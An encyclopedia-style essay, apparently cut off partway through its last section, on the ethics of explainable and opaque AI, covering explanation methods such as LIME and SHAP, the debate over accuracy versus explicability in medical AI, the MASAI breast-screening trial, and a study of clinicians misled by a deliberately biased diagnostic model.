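# The Ethics of Explainable AI and of Opaque AI Systems

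## What it means to explain an AI decision

Explainable AI (XAI) is a research field that develops methods for making the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. It exists because many of these systems, especially deep neural networks, combine so many calculations that nobody can follow how an input led to an output. Banks, hospitals, courts, employers and welfare offices use such systems to help make decisions about people. The ethics of explainable AI concerns whether these institutions should explain those decisions, to whom, and what an explanation would change. Some philosophers hold that people are owed reasons for decisions made about them, while others think accuracy and testing protect people better than explanations do. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) warn in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* that bad explanations can lead to wrong decisions, privacy violations and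 manipulation.

Martens and colleagues trace the term XAI to a project of DARPA, the US military's research agency, but the concern is older. MYCIN, a medical AI system of the 1970s, already had a large component for explaining its advice. People wrote MYCIN's rules by hand. In machine learning, which has largely replaced that approach, a program extracts patterns from past cases to produce a model. A model is a mathematical function that takes facts about a new case, known as features, and returns a score or a classification.

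### Three sources of opacity

A system is opaque to a person who cannot know the reasons for its output. In *How the machine thinks*, Burrell (2016) distinguished three sources of opacity: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, lack of technical expertise, and the nature and scale of machine learning.

All three can occur in a single loan refusal. Suppose a bank refuses Ana a loan because a model predicts that she will probably not repay. Ana cannot find out why the model predicted this because the bank treats it as a trade secret. The loan officer at her branch is allowed to open the technical file but cannot understand it. The bank's data scientists understand the file but cannot explain how the model's many thousands of numerical weights combined to produce her score. A court could solve Ana's problem by ordering disclosure, and a statistics course might solve the loan officer's. Neither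 would help the data scientists, who need a different model or some method for explaining this one.

The standard philosophical definition of opacity comes from Humphreys (2008), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*. A process is epistemically opaque to a person X at a time t if, at t, X does not know every epistemically relevant element of it. It is *essentially* opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X ever to know them all. Opacity is therefore relative to a person and, unless it is essential, to a time. Which elements are relevant can also depend on the person. One reader of a mathematical proof needs a step that another finds too trivial to write down. Philosophers of science have long disputed whether the user of an instrument must understand its insides to know that its readings are right, so calling a system opaque does not settle whether anyone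 should trust it.

In *Deep opacity in AI*, Müller (2025) grades opacity by who knows, or could know, the reasons for a decision. It is "shallow" when the bank could find out its reasons but does not tell Ana, "standard" when the bank's analysts do not know them either, and "deep" when the analysts could not possibly know them. Shallow opacity depends on the institution's power to withhold its reasons. An institution that blames complexity for its own secrecy is giving a bad excuse, and it takes some technical knowledge to recognize this.

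### Interpretable models and post-hoc explanations

An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow directly. If the bank refuses everyone whose debt payments exceed 40 percent of income, that rule is the explanation, and Ana can check it by hand. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, note that a simple model is its own best explanation. A model's size matters more than its type. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, observe that a linear model, which only adds up weighted features, stops being interpretable once hundreds of features contribute. Access to a model's workings is not enough either. An engineer can print out every weight in a neural network, and Sheh and Monteath (2018), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, grant that the printout would in a sense be a true explanation,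 but one that nobody could use.

A post-hoc explanation is an account of an opaque model's output that a separate method produces afterwards. Many such methods vary the model's inputs and record its outputs without examining its internals, so they work on models of any design. Because the method is separate from the model, its explanation can misdescribe how the model works.

Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one output, such as Ana's refusal, and a global explanation covers the model's behaviour as a whole. Ribeiro and colleagues warn against inferring one from the other, since a feature that matters a lot overall may matter little near a particular case, and vice versa. Even a good explanation of Ana's refusal will not show whether the bank treats women worse than men, because finding that out requires looking at many decisions together.

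Three post-hoc methods come up constantly:

- **LIME**, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, makes many altered copies of one case, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple formula to the results, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original. The user receives a short list of features with weights that hold only in the neighbourhood of that case. In their illustration a model predicts flu, and the list has sneezing and headache counting for the prediction and the absence of fatigue counting against it.
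- **SHAP**, from Lundberg and Lee, takes the gap between the model's average output and its output for this case and divides that gap among the features, by a rule from cooperative game theory. The user receives one positive or negative number per feature.
- A **counterfactual explanation** is a statement of what would have had to differ for the decision to come out otherwise, which software finds by searching for a change in the inputs that flips the output. In an example from Martens and colleagues, an income $200 higher would by itself have got the applicant the loan. The rest of the model stays undescribed.

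SHAP's arithmetic is easy to follow with two features. Suppose the model predicts an average repayment chance of 60 percent across all applicants. The average is 40 percent among applicants with Ana's income and 50 percent among those with her debts, and the prediction for Ana, who has both, is 20 percent. If income is considered first, it lowers the prediction by 20 points, and debts lower it by another 20. If debts are considered first, they lower it by 10 points and income lowers it by 30. SHAP averages the two orders, so it attributes 25 points of the 40-point fall to income and 15 to debts.

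Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that add up feature effects in this way, only this division of the gap meets three reasonable conditions, including that the parts sum to the model's actual output and that a feature's share never falls when the model changes to make that feature count for more. But the division may be of no use to Ana. She can't learn from "minus 25 for income" how much more she would have to earn or whether income ought to weigh so heavily. In practice, the software also estimates these numbers by sampling, and Martens and colleagues note that two runs on the same case can pick out different features as important.

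### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it describes what produced the output, and plausible to the degree that it seems convincing, whether or not it is faithful.

Suppose the bank's model uses only income and debts, but the bank tells Ana that it refused her because of unstable employment. Martens and colleagues give a mismatch of this kind as their example of an unfaithful explanation. Ana has changed jobs twice in a year, so she believes the bank. She stays for two years in a job she dislikes, applies again, and is refused again. Suppose instead that the model also uses the hour at which applicants submit the form, because in the bank's old records people who applied at night repaid less often. The bank tells Ana that applying at three in the morning was the deciding factor. This explanation is faithful, but she will find it absurd, and its absurdity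 gives her grounds to complain about the model.

An explanation can be unfaithful to the model even when nobody is being dishonest. SHAP, as Lundberg and Lee define it, measures how the expected output changes when a feature's value becomes known. Steady employment tends to go with higher income, so learning Ana's job history can change the expected output of a model that uses income but never uses job history. SHAP can then attribute part of the decision to her job history. Programmers can avoid this by treating the features as independent, but then they run the model on combinations of features that hardly any real applicant has.

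Ribeiro and colleagues concede that only a complete description of a model could be completely faithful, and they settle for an explanation that closely matches the model's outputs near the case in question. This is a weak standard because, as Sheh and Monteath point out, infinitely many explanations fit any finite set of decisions, only one corresponds to the process behind them, and the person receiving the explanation may be unable to tell the difference. When a service robot does something surprising, Sheh and Monteath would accept whatever explanation its user is most likely to understand, provided it fits the robot's behaviour, but for forensic work and legal compliance they want the real process. Explaining a refused loan surely belongs with the compliance cases.

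### Causes, motives and justifications

Even a perfectly faithful account of how the model arrived at Ana's score might not answer her question, because "why?" has several meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes three kinds of reason. Explanatory reasons account for why an action happened, and a causal explanation of a machine's output gives reasons of this kind. Motivating reasons are the considerations on which someone acted. Normative reasons count in favour of the action, and a justification consists of these reasons.

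An act can have one kind of reason and lack another. Othello kills Desdemona because he believes she has been unfaithful. His belief explains the killing and her supposed infidelity is his motive, but nothing justifies it, since she is innocent. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, a finance minister taxes sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a good reason for it, but she imposes it to enrich her husband's low-sugar drinks company.

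The same distinctions apply to Ana's case. If the hour at which she applied made the difference, that is a causal explanation of why her loan was refused, but it does not justify the refusal. The refusal could still be justified, perhaps because her debts are so large that any further loan would ruin her, even though that reason played no part in the model's computation.

Motives are hard to attribute to an AI system. Brand and Nannini (2023), in *Does Explainable AI Have Moral Value?*, describe the data behind a prediction as the system's "motivating reasons". That seems a stretch, because a motivating reason is something an agent takes into consideration, and *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) raises the question of how AI, which presumably has no mental states, could take part in the giving of reasons. The people involved do have motives, including the manager who bought the model to reduce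 defaults and the loan officer who approved its output.

Müller thinks that someone who asks "why?" after a rejected credit card application wants a justification and not just a list of causes. XAI research has mostly supplied causes. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2018), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, found that the field rarely defines justification. They cite a pair of definitions in which an explanation describes how the system arrived at a prediction, and a justification gives reasons to believe the prediction is correct. Even such a justification may not be what the applicant is asking for, since she could accept that the prediction is correct and still want to know whether it is fair to refuse her on that ground. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) states explicitly that feature contributions from LIME or SHAP do not amount to a legal or ethical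 justification.

Explaining why the system denied Ana credit is different from explaining why she is not creditworthy, as Martens and colleagues stress. A model can predict well from proxies that do not cause the outcome. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) goes further and argues that feature attributions are at best hints towards a hypothesis, and that they can mislead people into thinking they have causal insight. This warning is stronger for claims about the world than for claims about the model itself, because anyone who can run the model can change an input and see what happens.

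### Who wants an explanation, and whether anyone owes it

| Who | What they want it for | What they might ask about Ana's loan |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Finding faults and improving the model | Has the model picked up a quirk of our old records? |
| User (the loan officer) | Deciding whether to follow the output | Should I overrule this? |
| Decision-subject (Ana) | Understanding the decision, disputing it, doing better next time | Did they get something wrong, and what can I change? |
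| Auditor or regulator | Checking compliance with law and standards | Do similar applicants get similar treatment? |
| Public | Judging whether institutions should use such systems | Do we want banks to sort people this way? |

An explanation that suits one of these people may be useless to another. A SHAP chart, for example, helps a developer but confuses most applicants. Their interests also conflict. Martens and colleagues list greater acceptance of AI systems as one purpose of explanation. That is a goal of whoever sells or runs the system, but Ana benefits from accepting a decision only if it is sound.

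Most arguments for explanation treat it as a means to something else, such as safety, fairness or the correction of mistakes. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues had a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94 percent accuracy on held-out test data. Their explanation method, LIME, showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which has nothing to do with either topic. The word appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism class. This defect was not apparent from the accuracy figure. Such arguments depend on the evidence, so the case for explanation is weaker if another form of testing catches more defects with less effort.

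The other claim is that institutions owe people explanations out of respect for them as persons. Brand and Nannini come close to it with an argument from reciprocity, which they take from the philosopher Christine Korsgaard. On this argument, a moral duty binds two people only if each would accept its authority in the other's place. A business owner who demands that a bank judge her application on merit must grant the banker the same claim if their roles are reversed. People in such a relation must be able to share reasons. An AI system cannot exchange roles with an applicant, so the person using it must share the reasons, and a loan officer who endorses an opaque output can give no reason beyond the output itself.

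The loan officer could reply that the model's record of being right is itself a reason, and one that Ana could accept if she were behind the desk. Much of the disagreement between the two camps is about whether it is the right sort of reason. Brand and Nannini also call the value of XAI tools "instrumental" because the duty holds between people and the tools help them meet it. They acknowledge that this works only if the explanations are truthful.

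Suppose the bank's model never made a mistake or treated anyone unfairly. Someone who thinks the bank owes Ana reasons would say that it still wronged her if it refused her without explanation, while someone who values explanations only for catching errors would have no complaint.

*A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* (Robbins, 2019), which rejects a general requirement that AI be explicable, draws a related but different distinction between cases where an explanation would be useful and cases where acting without one would be wrong. Meteorologists would learn something from a weather model that could explain its forecasts, but nobody is wronged if it can't. For Robbins, acting without an explanation is wrong because of the harm that opacity may lead to, so even a strict requirement to explain would rest on consequences rather than respect.

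### The principle of explicability

The best-known formulation of the demand for explanation comes from *AI4People* (Floridi, Cowls et al., 2018). The paper compares six sets of ethical principles for AI, 47 principles in all, with the four that bioethicists commonly use: beneficence (do good), non-maleficence (do no harm), autonomy and justice. The four cover most of what the six documents contain. Floridi and colleagues argue that they omit the need to understand AI decision-making and hold it to account, which all six documents express in some form. They call the missing principle explicability and give it two parts: intelligibility, which answers "how does it work?", and accountability, which answers "who is responsible for the way it works?"

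The argument for adding explainability is mostly that it serves other goals. People must understand what good or harm an AI system does before they can judge whether it is beneficial. They need to know how it would act in their place before they can sensibly choose to delegate to it. And when something goes wrong, they need some understanding of why it happened to hold the developers and operators responsible.

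A bank can provide either part without the other. It might publish every detail of its model without naming anyone who answers for it, or name a responsible director who has no idea how the model works. Neither part establishes whether a decision was justified, so Ana could learn how the model works and who is in charge of it, and still not know whether the bank had good reason to turn her down.

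Floridi and colleagues did not say how binding the principle is. In *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics*, Cheon (2025) proposes treating it as a prima facie duty, which holds unless a weightier consideration overrides it, and limiting it to morally significant uses. For instance, the duty could be overridden by the need for a more accurate diagnosis or by an emergency that leaves no time to explain. Cheon also argues that the duty has two purposes, to give the people who receive decisions a warranted basis for trust and to protect the autonomy of the people who make them.

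Any duty to explain an AI decision has to be assessed separately for each use, such as reading a scan, rating a teacher or flagging a benefit claim. In each case, someone has to ask what kind of explanation, if any, the institution owes the person affected, and whether it would help that person in ways that an accurate, well-tested system and a working right of appeal would not.

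## Medical AI that is accurate but cannot be explained

In 2020 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose research on neural networks underlies most current AI, posted a thought experiment on Twitter. A cancer patient has to choose between an AI surgeon that cures 90 percent of its patients but cannot explain how it works, and a human surgeon who cures 80 percent and can explain. Hinton asked whether people would want the AI surgeon to be illegal, which would leave ten more patients in every hundred uncured.

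Hinton also doubts that people can explain themselves as well as they think. In the University of Toronto's *A recipe to save lives*, he gives the example that people can read a written number without being able to say how they did it.

The two cure rates may not be comparable, though. Mayo (2022), in *The AI/ML Wars*, asks where the success rates in such examples come from, since the patients with the most difficult conditions may go to the human. Suppose that both surgeons cure 95 percent of easy cases and 45 percent of hard ones. If 90 percent of the AI's patients are easy cases but only 70 percent of the human's are, the AI cures 90 percent of its patients overall and the human cures 80 percent. The two are equally good, so the patient has no reason to prefer either. Assigning patients to the surgeons at random would remove this problem, so assume that someone has done so and that the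 AI really is better.

### The case for putting accuracy first

The philosopher Alex London made the general argument in 2019, a year before Hinton's post. He argues that people who expect experts to explain their advice have in mind something like structural engineering, where an engineer knows the loads on a bridge and the properties of its materials well enough to say why it will stand. Doctors seldom have that kind of knowledge. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilize mood for half a century although nobody is certain why it works. They justified using both drugs by the fact that patients got better.

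Plausible explanations have sometimes misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return. A series of clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false. London concludes that careful testing deserves more trust than the theories meant to explain the results.

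Doctors cannot always explain their judgements either. Patients are often older than the people in drug trials, or have other illnesses, so doctors adjust treatment based on experience. They draw on associations that they may be unable to state and that their colleagues cannot inspect. If medicine accepts this, London sees no reason to reject a model for being opaque. A hospital that chooses a less accurate model because it is easier to understand will miss diseases it could have found and send people for tests they do not need. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" unless patients get something in return.

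This debate matters only when an opaque model is more accurate than the best interpretable one. Some researchers, such as the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, doubt that this is often the case.

*The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare* (Freyer et al., 2024), a review of the ethical literature on AI decision support, calls London's point the double standard argument and reports several replies to it. One is that confounding is more likely to distort the evidence for an AI system than the evidence for a drug. Another is that a doctor, unlike an opaque model, can at least say something useful about how she reached her view.

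The second reply exposes a weakness in the comparison with drugs. A doctor who prescribes lithium doesn't know how it acts on the brain, but she knows she is giving it to this patient because he has bipolar disorder and lithium helps people who have it. With an opaque diagnostic model, nobody can say what in the patient's scan led to the diagnosis, so the missing knowledge is about the patient himself. London's comparison with a doctor's hunches is closer, although a colleague can question a doctor about her hunch and may get part of an answer.

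Hospitals already use some opaque devices to judge individual patients. In *Building a house without foundations?*, an interview study of intensive-care staff in 24 countries, one participant with a background in anaesthesia describes monitors whose precise algorithms are patented: "We just get a number." These monitors are opaque because of secrecy rather than complexity. The same participant adds that a skilled anaesthetist can form an independent opinion from the patient's raw brain-wave recording, which is harder to do when a model finds patterns that no doctor can see.

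### What counts as evidence of reliability

Replacing an explanation with a track record requires a standard for what makes a track record good. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, propose computational reliabilism. Reliabilism is the view that a belief or output may be trusted if the process behind it is usually right, even when nobody understands that process. In their example, a hospital uses an opaque system to calculate chemotherapy doses. Because the system is reliable, staff are justified in believing that a given dose is right without having to follow the calculation.

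Durán and Jongsma take four indicators of reliability from earlier work on computer simulations. Developers verify and validate the system by comparing its results with known solutions and experimental data. They analyse its robustness to learn whether a result reflects something real or is an artefact of how they built the model. They look at its history of successes and failures in use. They also rely on experts to judge both the system and its results. A high score on one test set would provide only part of this evidence.

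The expert's role can be decisive. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, gives the example of a system that scores people's criminality from photographs of their faces. Even if it did well on a technical test, it would fail by the standards of computational reliabilism, because experts know that face shape does not reliably indicate criminality. But experts can object to this system only because they know what it uses. If they know only that a model uses "the scan", they have much less to object to.

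Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanation tools cannot solve the problem of opacity. A program that produces a heatmap or a decision tree to show how a model works is itself complicated. The doctor understands this program no better than she understands the model, so she has no good reason to believe its explanation. This is a fair objection to post-hoc explanations, but it doesn't apply to interpretable models, which need no second program. Durán and Jongsma also waver on transparency, saying first that their theory does not require it and later that it is necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing that an opaque algorithm is reliable.

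### A trial of AI-supported breast screening

The MASAI trial, a large study of breast screening in Sweden, tested an opaque AI system by measuring its results. Researchers at Lund University and elsewhere randomly assigned 105,934 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening supported by a commercial AI system. The system's developers had trained and tested it on more than 200,000 scans, according to The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*. It gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The system also marked suspicious areas on the images. These marks show a radiologist where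 to look, but not why the area is suspicious or how the system arrived at its score.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between a normal screening result and the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. They tend to be aggressive, and a good screening programme has few of them. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the final results.

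| | With AI support | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers designed the trial to show that AI support was no more than 20 percent worse than the standard method, and it narrowly passed this test. The ratio of the interval cancer rate with AI support to the rate without it was 0.88, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are consistent with anything from 35 percent fewer interval cancers to 18 percent more. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announces "fewer missed cancer cases" based on 82 interval cancers with AI support against 93 without, but a difference of that size could easily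 be due to chance (p = 0.41). The rise in sensitivity is better supported (p = 0.031). Earlier reports from the trial found that AI support led radiologists to detect 29 percent more cancers and reduced their reading work by 44 percent.

This is about as favourable as evidence gets for London's argument. Nobody had to explain a single risk score to find out that women were at least roughly as safe with the system as without it. However, a radiologist still read every scan in the trial, so the results do not support letting the system read scans alone. A country with different scanners or a different population also could not assume it would get the same results.

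### A dangerous rule behind a good score

A model can do well in testing because it has learned something that would kill patients if doctors acted on it. The best-known example comes from a 1990s research project, which Rich Caruana and colleagues described in 2015. The project trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. A neural network made the most accurate predictions. But a simpler program, which learned readable rules from the same records, produced the rule that patients with asthma were *less* likely to die of pneumonia.

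Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than other patients in the records, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care and treated them aggressively. A hospital that used the prediction to send them home would have withheld the care that kept their death rate low. The researchers had good reason to think that the neural network had learned the same pattern, so they preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct.

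Testing on more records from the same hospitals would not have revealed the danger, because asthma patients in those records had also received intensive care. The rule would therefore have improved the network's score.

A defender of accuracy can reply that the network accurately predicted who would die under the usual care, and that the mistake would have been to use those predictions to decide who needed care in the first place. On this view, the hospital should test the model in its intended role, as MASAI did. But reading the rule exposed the problem faster and harmed nobody. If some hospitals had admitted patients on the model's advice as a trial, that would also have exposed the problem, but some asthma patients might have died.

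Still, doctors could spot the problem by reading the rule only because they already knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. If a model had learned an equally misleading rule about an obscure blood value, they might not have noticed.

The same worry applies to Hinton's surgeon. Imagine that it moves to a new hospital, where the patients or the equipment differ from those it was developed with. There is a probability *q* that its cure rate falls to 60 percent without anyone noticing. Its expected cure rate is then

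90(1 − *q*) + 60*q* = 90 − 30*q* percent.

This is higher than the human surgeon's 80 percent only if *q* is less than one third. A patient who thinks an unnoticed failure is more likely than that should choose the human, despite the AI's better record. An explanation would help this patient to the extent that it made a failure less likely or easier to notice.

But a hospital can also notice failures by counting cures, without any explanation of how the AI works. If the AI really cured 90 percent of its patients, the chance of eight or more failures in twenty operations would be less than one in two thousand, so a hospital that saw eight would have good reason to stop using it. If the failing hospital discovers the problem after a fifth of its patients and sends the rest to the human surgeon, its average cure rate is 76 percent instead of 60, and the AI keeps its overall advantage until *q*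 reaches about 71 percent.

This kind of monitoring can't detect a problem until the outcomes it counts are known. Doctors may need years to learn whether a cancer is cured. The last women joined MASAI in December 2022, and according to Lund University, the last participants completed the two-year follow-up in December 2025. If a screening system began to miss cancers after a change of scanner, tracking interval cancers alone would be a slow way to find out.

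Reliability varies from place to place. Durán and Jongsma mention Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatments, which was not equally reliable at Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York and at the Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen. Hackstadt (2026), in *Beyond Explainability*, describes a similar problem with the software company Epic's proprietary model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A 2021 investigation found that the model performed worse than Epic had claimed and wore staff out with false alarms. It also relied on signs that a doctor already suspected sepsis, such as an order for a diagnostic test. Hackstadt blames the model's opacity for hiding this circular reasoning, but outside testing measured the poor performance. Unfortunately, that testing came after hospitals had started to use the model.

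So the accuracy-first position needs tests that are independent, local and early, and several of its supporters ask for them. Mayo quotes Ghassemi and colleagues, who want thorough validation in as many different populations as possible instead of explanations of individual outputs. She also quotes Babic and colleagues, who want regulators to put more weight on clinical trials, at least for higher-risk devices. Mayo agrees about trials where they are feasible. She also points out that an interpretable model is not automatically well tested, which supporters of interpretability can easily forget.

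### Value judgements and informed consent

Even if every failure of a system were noticed, its results could not settle what to do for a patient. Durán and Jongsma themselves argue that reliable results justify a doctor in believing something but are not enough to justify acting on it.

They illustrate this with an algorithm that predicts whether a premature baby will develop sepsis. When the algorithm predicts a raised risk, some doctors would give antibiotics at once to be safe. Others, also to be safe, would wait for the first symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never fall ill. The first group will treat some babies needlessly, and the second will treat some too late. More accurate predictions would reduce both kinds of mistake, but while any uncertainty remains, someone has to decide which mistake is worse.

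When the patient is an adult, that decision is partly hers. A system that ranks cancer treatments by how long patients survive may put a gruelling treatment first when she would prefer a shorter life with less suffering. A post on BMJ's *Journal of Medical Ethics* blog describes a hypothetical chemotherapy that would improve the quality of a patient's life but not prolong it. An algorithm based only on length of life would classify her as ineligible, leaving her values out of the decision.

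Durán and Jongsma reply that the harm to the patient here comes from a lack of choice. A perfectly transparent program that offered her one treatment and ignored her wishes would be just as bad. They propose that the system list several suitable treatments, that the system or the doctor add the risks and side effects, and that the doctor discuss them with the patient. They think a doctor can do all this without being able to explain the algorithm.

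This seems right, but the patient also needs to know what the ranking measures. If "best" means "longest survival", the list contains a value judgement that she cannot see. Developers can disclose it, since they chose what to train the system to predict. Stating the goal of an opaque system is much easier than explaining one of its outputs, and doing so answers much of the objection.

A more fundamental objection, already raised in Ana's case, is that respect for people requires giving them reasons. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) accepts the comparison with poorly understood drugs as long as only medical outcomes matter, but doubts that an opaque system's deliberations can count as reasons for how a doctor treats a patient. The objection applies more strongly to some treatment decisions than to others. A surgeon who operates because an opaque scan-reader found a tumour,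 and a biopsy confirmed it, can give her patient an excellent reason. She can explain far less if the system itself recommended the operation and she has no other evidence for it.

This disagreement has practical consequences for informed consent. To consent to treatment, a patient needs information that is complete enough and understandable. According to Freyer and colleagues, one group of ethicists holds that neither patients nor doctors can participate properly in the decision if they cannot understand the AI's recommendation. Others answer that the average patient understands neither medicine nor AI in depth and has never needed a full causal account to consent. They think it is enough to disclose the system's risks and benefits or, in Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm's version, how it uses data, how it may be biased, how well it performs and what part it plays in the diagnosis.

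Hinton's patient could give some sort of informed consent, since he knows the cure rates and that nobody can explain the AI. But he may lack information about his own case. The human surgeon could tell him that his tumour lies close to an artery and that his chances are therefore below average. An opaque system might also give him an individual estimate, perhaps a more accurate one, but he could not discuss with it whether the artery was the problem or whether another operation would avoid it.

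Some medical disputes are about the reason for a decision. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* considers cases in which doctors want to withdraw treatment that they believe can no longer help. Conflicts with families often arise because nobody has made clear whether the doctors think the treatment is futile or are rationing scarce resources. Even an accurate prediction that the patient will die is a poor answer to that question if it comes without an explanation. By contrast, a woman who attends routine screening mostly wants to know whether she has cancer. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025) reviews the arguments on both sides and finds a compelling case against opaque systems that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

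### What the public and the ethicists think

Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, ran seven studies with 2,475 participants in the United States and Britain. They first asked how important it was for AI to be explainable, even if it was accurate, in about twenty uses ranging from medical treatment to organizing pictures. In representative samples from both countries, the average answer was about 3.7 on a scale from 1 to 5. Participants cared more about explainability when the stakes were high or when the system distributed something scarce. In a later study, participants rated explainability almost as highly for systems that were 90 percent accurate as for those that were 60 percent accurate.

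The answers changed when participants had to trade accuracy for explainability. The researchers gave them a slider with a completely accurate but unexplainable system at one end and a completely explainable but wholly inaccurate one at the other. On average, people leaned towards accuracy, and they leaned further when the stakes were high or resources were scarce, the same conditions that had made them value explanations more. In the largest study, with 1,344 Americans, this further shift towards accuracy was extremely small.

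These results are weak evidence that people would choose Hinton's AI surgeon. People leaned towards accuracy only moderately, which is surprising because a wholly inaccurate system is useless however well one understands it. The instructions also defined accuracy in terms of making fewer mistakes, which the authors admit may have made it more attractive. Only one of the five scenarios in the slider studies was medical, and it was about who should get a vaccine, not about diagnosis or surgery.

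Nussberger and colleagues worry about the consequences of such preferences. They use the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain's term "intellectual debt" for answers that people obtain without understanding them. London's example of a drug with an unknown mechanism also gives a reason to want to know how things work, because such a drug may work well alone but be dangerous in combination with another. Likewise, an opaque diagnostic system might pass every test and then perform badly once a hospital connects it to a second system that decides who gets a scarce treatment.

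*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* reports on two citizens' juries, groups of ordinary people who discussed the trade-off before giving their views. It concludes that citizens may value explainability less in healthcare than elsewhere, and less than professionals often assume. Jurors who favoured accuracy pointed to the effects of decisions on people's lives and the efficiency of services. Those who favoured explanations wanted people to be able to learn from decisions and to find and correct biases.

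Freyer and colleagues found no clear agreement among ethicists either. They searched three databases for works from 2016 to 2024 that took a reasoned position on whether AI decision support in healthcare must be explainable. Of the 44 works they included, 17 said it must and 27 rejected a general requirement. Ten of those 27 argued that the need depended on circumstances such as the level of risk, the degree of automation or the current standard of care. These counts don't show which side has the better arguments.

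The lack of agreement matters because Freyer and colleagues read the European Union's AI Act of 2024 as settling the question for medical devices by requiring either interpretable models or post-hoc explanations. The provisions they quote are less definite. These provisions require that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to interpret its output correctly and understand its capacities and limitations. A hospital could plausibly argue that good documentation and training achieve this for an opaque system.

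### Explaining the decision instead of the model

Recent defenders of explanation challenge London by his own standard, patient outcomes. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, writing in the *Cambridge Quarterly of Healthcare Ethics* in 2023, suggest that a preference for highly accurate opaque systems may itself be a lethal prejudice, because a less accurate model could do more for patients' health if it is easier to interpret. A model's accuracy alone does not determine its effect on patients' health, because a doctor has to make use of the output.

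Buijsman develops this point with experiments on people who work with AI. In one, 181 professional recruiters assessed job candidates with an AI assistant. Those whose assistant was 85 percent accurate did worse than those whose assistant was 75 percent accurate, apparently because they made less effort. People can also make the opposite mistake and ignore a system that is better than they are. Buijsman expects good explanations to help with both problems, although he admits that the common explanation methods have so far brought little or no improvement. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* (2026) is more optimistic about these methods and argues that even an approximate explanation can help a clinician justify a decision she has made with AI.

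These difficulties do not refute the accuracy-first argument where someone has measured the final outcome. Buijsman concedes that if an opaque system leads to better results despite them, there is no outcome-based reason to replace it with a less accurate process that people can explain. MASAI meets that condition better than most studies, since it compared what radiologists achieved with and without the AI. For systems that nobody has tested in such a trial, the example of the recruiters is a reason for caution.

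Buijsman proposes requiring an explanation of the decision, not of the model. Hospitals could keep using opaque systems, but they should avoid ones whose output is more or less the final decision, with a human merely checking it. This would rule out Hinton's surgeon, at least without strong evidence that it does better, and even with such evidence Buijsman would see patients lose some ability to question what happens to them.

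Breast screening fits the proposal better. A radiologist who calls a woman back for further tests can point to the shadow she saw on the scan, a reason the woman can understand and question regardless of what the AI did. If a single radiologist overlooks a woman's cancer, however, she can learn that no second radiologist looked at her scan because the AI gave it a low score, but nobody can tell her why the score was low.

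## Doctors who were shown explanations of a biased AI

The US Food and Drug Administration asks developers to make an AI model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether clinicians who can review a model's logic catch its errors, by giving them advice from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased.

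The participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states. They read about patients with acute respiratory failure, saw their test results and chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. On two cases without AI, they were right 73.0 percent of the time. They also judged six cases with an AI's ratings, which came from a reasonably accurate standard model in three cases and a biased one in the other three. The researchers randomly chose 226 of the clinicians to see a heatmap as well, which coloured the parts of the X-ray that had most influenced the rating.

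| Change from 73.0%, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) | Rating only | Rating and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

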